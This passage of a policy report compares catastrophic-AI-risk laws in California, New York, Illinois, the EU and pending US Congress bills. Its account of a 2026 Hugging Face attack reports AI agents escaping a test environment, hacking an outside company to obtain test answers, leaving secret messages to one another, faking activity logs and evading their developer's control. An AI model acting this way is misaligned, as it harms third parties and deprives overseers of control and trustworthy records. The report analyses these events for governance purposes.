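Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

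SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
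- evading the control of its developer or user

The Act never mentions human extinction. An AI system that killed everyone would pass the threshold of 50 people, but a company can meet its duties in the same way whether the danger is to 60 people or to eight billion. The words "single incident" also seem to exclude a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they cannot take them back.

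The Act also does not set a safety standard for models to meet. Each large company writes a framework with its own thresholds and safeguards, and then has to follow it. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalties give the law some force, but they also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

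SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large companies must set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to the employee who gave the warning. But the new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

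### How California's text changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. That July, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding disclosure rules, based on recommendations from a working group Newsom had convened. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the AI policy group Encode.

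Under an earlier version of the bill, companies would have reported incidents to the Attorney General, who could have updated the definition of a large developer without new legislation, according to the California State Assembly. That version set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the final figure of 50 people made the law stricter.

Most of the other changes helped the companies. The California State Assembly lists new exemptions, lighter duties for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a change that makes some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it.

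Under the narrowed definition, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury, and by then a warning is much less useful.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the bill with text from California's law.

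The original bill for New York's RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final Act instead uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

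In some ways New York's law is still stronger than California's. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so it could clarify vague terms without waiting for the legislature. Large developers must also file ownership details with the department.

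Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It too sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state requires this and that audits start on 1 January 2028. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic, the group Secure AI, the state emergency agency and Senate Republicans negotiated amendments that delayed the starting date and clarified that the Act creates no civil liability.

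Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which mostly means whether it follows its own framework. They will not certify that its models are safe. Because the company chooses its auditors, they may be reluctant to upset it. But they can see internal records that state officials would otherwise have to demand, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report.

### The European Union

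The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the only one of the four laws that directly requires companies to reduce the danger. This requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

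The EU AI Act defines systemic risks as those from the most capable models that could spread widely and either harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, or seriously affect the European market. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and difficulties in keeping AI under human control, but not human extinction.

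The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy then argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly because they feared for European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise gave all general-purpose models light duties and kept the stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

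A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which appeared on 10 July. Developers who follow it must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

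The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the systemic-risk duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
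|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of any size whose models pose systemic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No number |
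| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Financial regulator and Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single Californian penalty of that size would hardly matter to it except as bad publicity. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million.

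### An attack that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, running on a released model and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

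*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether state laws in California, New York and Illinois covered an AI security incident in which nobody was hurt. The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the incident happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

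Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the attack caused limited financial damage. They also object to the rule's design, because officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe without details that only a report would provide.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The case for requiring one has since grown stronger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. About 700 agents joined the attack, and a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the incident met every condition,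 but a reporting duty that needs so much legal argument will not work well in an emergency.

The Office told Mission Local that the law isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Some threshold for reporting is sensible, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. But an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is well above any reasonable threshold.

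Earlier bills might have covered the attack, and Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 listed several kinds of incident that did not require injury, but each had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack did so. New York's original bill had a similar list, which included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers replaced that list with California's definition four months before the attack.

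Because OpenAI did not have to report, it could set the terms of outside investigations. It limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first with that rating. The Midas Project argued that the company had failed to follow its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes legally binding. Only the Attorney General can bring a case for penalties, so the group could not test its claim in court.

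Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are complying. Anyone can read a company's framework, but incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California has had more success with its ordinary powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*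 cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned that figure through an investigation, not through the reporting system it had created for such dangers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

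### How durable the laws are

SB 53's obligations on companies have no expiry date, but they could still become outdated. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the law's threshold, and SB 53 itself says that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission, by contrast, can itself change the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

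| Law | In force? | Funded? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duties on companies | Yes | The Act provides no money for enforcement | In part; compliance is hard to check |
| SB 53, public computing cluster | Only once the legislature appropriates money | Not by the Act | Plan due by January 2027, if funded |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers contribute to the regulator's costs | Too early to judge |
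| SB 315 | From January 2027 | Companies hire the auditors | Too early to judge |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | From the EU budget | Too early to judge the fines |

The computing cluster, CalCompute, would give researchers and others outside the big companies access to powerful computers. SB 53 creates only an unpaid group to plan it, and even that provision takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. The legislature could therefore take credit for the idea while postponing the cost.

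California chose an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes to read companies' reports, and Illinois also chose its emergency agency. New York's arrangement looks more secure. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will share the cost of administering the ownership filings, so at least that work should depend less on the yearly state budget. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though they also worked on much besides catastrophic risk.

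SB 53 is also weak on information sharing. It lets California pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the federal government, but has no such provision for companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena point out that these summaries may contain the most important information about national security, because companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

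The Hugging Face attack has at least created pressure to strengthen California's SB 53. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent seizing control of OpenAI's own systems, which California alleges has also happened. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules to stop models from getting around internal security.

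Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws went further in September, calling on the leading companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact. Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In late November he was considering a special session of the legislature on AI safety but wanted legislative leaders to agree first (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). He leaves office in early January, when California's yearly public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due to begin.

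## Bills in the US Congress on catastrophic AI risk

Members of Congress disagree about how strictly to regulate the most capable AI, and about whether states may regulate it too. Several bills would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. By early December 2026 none of the proposals below had become law, and this Congress has until 3 January 2027 to pass them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Money and expiry | Latest position |
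|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Government tests before release | Programme ends after seven years unless renewed | No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans and outside audits | $100 million a year for 2027–2029; override of state laws ends after three years | Draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
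| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety plans, audits and emergency orders | Official summary mentions neither | In House committees in September |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Duty to prevent catastrophes; power to block models | No published text | Under negotiation in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Ban is permanent | Introduced on 23 September |

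### Tests at the Energy Department

Maggie Hassan and four other senators introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office to oversee advanced AI. The bill expired when the previous Congress ended in January 2025.

Later that year Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut proposed giving oversight to the Energy Department instead. Their bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a new programme there for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, so it has experience handling dangerous secrets.

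The tests would cover loss of control, but also more familiar harms. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes significant damage to jobs, economic competition or civil liberties. A small team of testers could easily spend most of its time on these. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

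The programme's seven-year limit is riskier than an expiring spending authorization because it would end the testing programme itself. But the bill would make the future of testing more secure than it is now. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this work informally and that a law would make sure it continued.

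### The fight over state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Preemption was therefore already contentious when Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the pandemic bill, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

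The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes duties much like California's, with the same revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines. Large companies would also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety framework was good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a company follows its own rules.

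The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years and let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers. The fees could make the centre less dependent on yearly appropriations than the asteroid search and the pandemic grants have been.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models, but not their use, for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI was already running ads against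 preemption in Trahan's home state.

Supporters of preemption say that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This worry is reasonable for AI regulation in general but weak for catastrophic risk, because New York and Illinois took their main definitions from California. The better argument is that an AI catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and that the federal government knows more about weapons and cyberattacks than any state does.

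### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's catastrophic-risk provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in the week of 21 July. It would override only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. In a statement, Trahan's office credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Carson's group, ARI, was less satisfied, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

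The three-year limit on preemption may have been dropped. Roll Call still mentioned it in September, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no end date. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the summary does not list whistleblowers among the subjects the bill covers.

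The duties increase with a company's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $50 million must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss.

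The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the largest companies, those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, to hire a licensed verifier with access to internal records. The verifier would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

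This is a cost-benefit test, and it can give strange answers. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $100 billion, and values each life at the $7 million that Posner cites. An accident that killed 51 people, just enough to count as a catastrophe, would cost $357 million. The model could pass even if that accident were certain. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, at a cost of $56,000 trillion, so the highest acceptable chance of it would be:

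$100 billion ÷ $56,000 trillion ≈ 1 in 560,000

Nobody can measure a probability that small for an AI model. Willis and colleagues could not quantify AI risk in the assessment that Congress ordered in 2022. Verifiers would probably judge whether a company's precautions were sensible, which is useful but is not what the definition requires.

The bill is better than the state laws at defining what companies must report. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would theft of a model's weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, although the bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control".

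The bill is worse at keeping up with the technology, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law.

The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing and then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, which is about 18% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

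No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This limit would probably conflict with a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who want powerful models to have a "kill switch." Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The official summary does not mention funding for the new office, which would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. Agencies miss about half of such deadlines. If the office missed the deadline for licensing verifiers, the largest companies would have no licensed verifier to hire. But companies would still have to publish frameworks and arrange compliance audits. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, so a hostile or understaffed administration could not stop enforcement altogether.

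In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House had also referred it to the science committee.

### The Senate's unpublished draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

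A duty of care goes further than a duty to publish a plan, because a company could follow its own plan and still be careless. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a duty of care in March 2026, but her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, who would be only some of the victims of an AI catastrophe.

The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. To concentrate on child safety, Cruz had cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August recess. He said in September that the committee might hold another.

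### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It has the clearest provision on human extinction of any of these bills.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Sanders bill defines artificial superintelligence as any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The bill would permanently ban anyone in the US from building or deploying such a system.

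The sponsors changed the definition while writing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, also covered systems that only matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It mentioned disempowerment but not destruction.

Both parts of the final definition would be hard to apply. AI already beats most people at many intellectual tasks, and no agreed test shows when "many" has become "most". The second part describes the danger better, but officials could not safely test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so they would have to infer this from lesser abilities.

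The bill therefore lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, while Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because a strict ban on deceptive systems might apply to models that companies already use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, faked parts of their activity logs.

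Work would stop at once on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

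The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

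Under this design, the pause would continue until the department was ready, whereas disaster protections usually disappear when Congress does not fund them or a president does not staff them, as happened when the White House pandemic office emptied. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget. A president could still decline to prosecute violations, and Congress would be under heavy pressure to repeal the pause if staffing took years.

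Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both see the risk as more than a low-probability one, and a ban is easy to justify for anyone who agrees with them.

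The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a pause without an international agreement. Their objection is strong if the main danger is that China gets powerful AI first, but much weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, because winning the race would then not protect the winner. If developers elsewhere carried on, though, a pause in one country would only delay that danger. To address this, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on treaties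 to ban superintelligence worldwide, though the American pause would not depend on those treaties. The sponsors also want to use export controls.

### Congress before and after the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July 2026 had most of the features of Birkland's focusing events. The table shows what Congress did before and after it.

| | Before the attack became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
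| Proposed | Hawley and Blumenthal's tests; Blackburn's duty of care; a moratorium on data centres; the Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act; Stop Rogue AI Act; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Committee work | A committee approved an earlier AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar in the previous Congress | Cruz raised the possibility of a session on a new bill |
| Passed | A planning duty in the defence act for 2026 | No law regulating catastrophic AI risk by early December |

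The one measure that passed was part of the annual defense bill, as the 2022 law on global catastrophes had been. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by April 2026 to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee must consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its work concerns how the armed forces should use such systems as much as the risks. This fits the prediction that legislatures pass planning duties more easily than costly ones.

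The attack affected how members argued. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week". But the sponsors had published most of the bill's main ideas seven weeks earlier, which supports Kingdon's view that advocates attach existing proposals to new problems.

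Sanders also had a related proposal from March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the superintelligence ban on 3 September, and Common Dreams also links the ban to security lapses at Anthropic and Meta. The attack was therefore only one of several influences. By then, the heads of leading AI companies were also asking for more oversight.

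The same week, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary guidelines. The attack thus led to both a bill that would stop advanced AI development and one that would require very little of companies.

Less than five months have passed since the attack, so it is too early to say that it failed as a focusing event. South Korea changed its law within about two months of its first MERS case, but Congress passed the US pandemic law more than a year after the avian influenza scare began. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several finished proposals, but the proposals lacked political support. Roll Call reported in mid-September that no bill had a critical mass of support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that the US would lose its lead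 over China under a moratorium.

Unlike the argument over pandemic powers, the division does not yet follow party lines. Most of the main proposals have sponsors from both parties, and Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both oppose data centres.

### The President and the November elections

President Trump's position has changed several times. At the start of June, he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 14 September, after dire warnings from the industry, he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Eight days later, at the United Nations, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win overall.

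The administration has since become more willing to discuss the danger, but Trump has not backed any of these bills. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation". A later president could easily abandon voluntary reviews and a task force.

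The November elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January. Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the floor, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally take over. She wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so a preemption bill would probably need stricter rules to get through a committee she chaired.

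This does not make the superintelligence ban likely. In September, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, chose Trahan's work on AI as an example of the party's. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which Democrats cannot reach without Republicans. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

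## Whether the earlier record applies to AI

The record of earlier catastrophe laws suggests an argument about AI:

1. Laws against global catastrophes have tended to run short of money, miss their deadlines or lapse.
2. AI provisions resemble those laws in the respects that caused this.
3. AI provisions will therefore tend to fare the same way.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI resembles the earlier cases. Even many failed laws would be weak evidence about AI if they failed for reasons that don't apply to it.

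### How bad the record is

The criticism that these laws lapse is the least accurate, since the asteroid, pandemic and global catastrophe laws are all wholly or mostly in force. The evidence of delay and lack of money is stronger, though some of the work succeeded, such as the search for kilometre-sized asteroids and BARDA's work on vaccines.

Three American laws are a tiny sample, and their delays were probably due in part to the ordinary slowness of government, which officials carrying out AI laws will also face. This supports a milder forecast, that AI provisions will do about as badly as other laws rather than worse.

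The sample may also be biased, because people look for neglect where a disaster has happened or a deadline has passed. A law that has quietly dealt with a rare catastrophe for decades, such as the US law on nuclear accidents, attracts less attention.

### What an analogy can show

Writers on AI often compare it to older dangers. The economist Acemoglu (2021) opens *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Nuclear technology is a more common comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it acknowledges that the sources of AI risk can seem less clear.

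Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons have one use, while AI is useful across the economy. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI research, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which approaches have failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

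This is a good defence of using analogies to design laws, but the history of the asteroid law helps predict how an AI law will fare only if the same causes are at work. The most likely causes of the earlier trouble were dependence on yearly budgets, little political reward for prevention, and the lack of anyone with a strong stake in the work. The fact that AI is software matters here only if it changes one of these causes.

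### Two laws that bind an industry

Most AI laws depend less on yearly budgets than the earlier laws did, because they require companies to do most of the work. Congress has also required other industries to deal with rare disasters, and two of those laws turned out very differently from each other.

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at nuclear plants. Electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the bargain that Congress offered them. Reactor owners accept all liability to the public for a nuclear accident and give up most of their legal defences after a severe one. In return, the law caps what they can owe. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of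 all 95 large reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The total available is:

$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A surcharge can add 5% to the owners' contributions, and Congress would decide who pays for any damage above the cap. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims so far, but the payments came to only about $71 million in today's money.

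Congress has extended the Act five times. The latest extension, part of a March 2024 spending law, passed 21 months before the Act was due to expire and lasts until the end of 2065. The nuclear industry regards the cap as a condition for building any new reactor. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress renewed it without a hearing. Critics also call the cap a subsidy, and they have a point, because the 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

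The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2007 and did not last nearly as long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), companies that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them. Owners of high-risk sites also had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, staff checks and incident reports. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that protects infrastructure, had to approve each plan.

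Nearly everyone involved wanted to keep the programme. Congress had already extended it four times with bipartisan support, according to the security news site HSToday, and the chemical distributors' association pressed for another extension. The chemical-compliance company 3E reports that the American Chemistry Council and law enforcement agencies also supported this. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to continue the programme for two years. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other rules, and senators left for the summer without taking up the bill.

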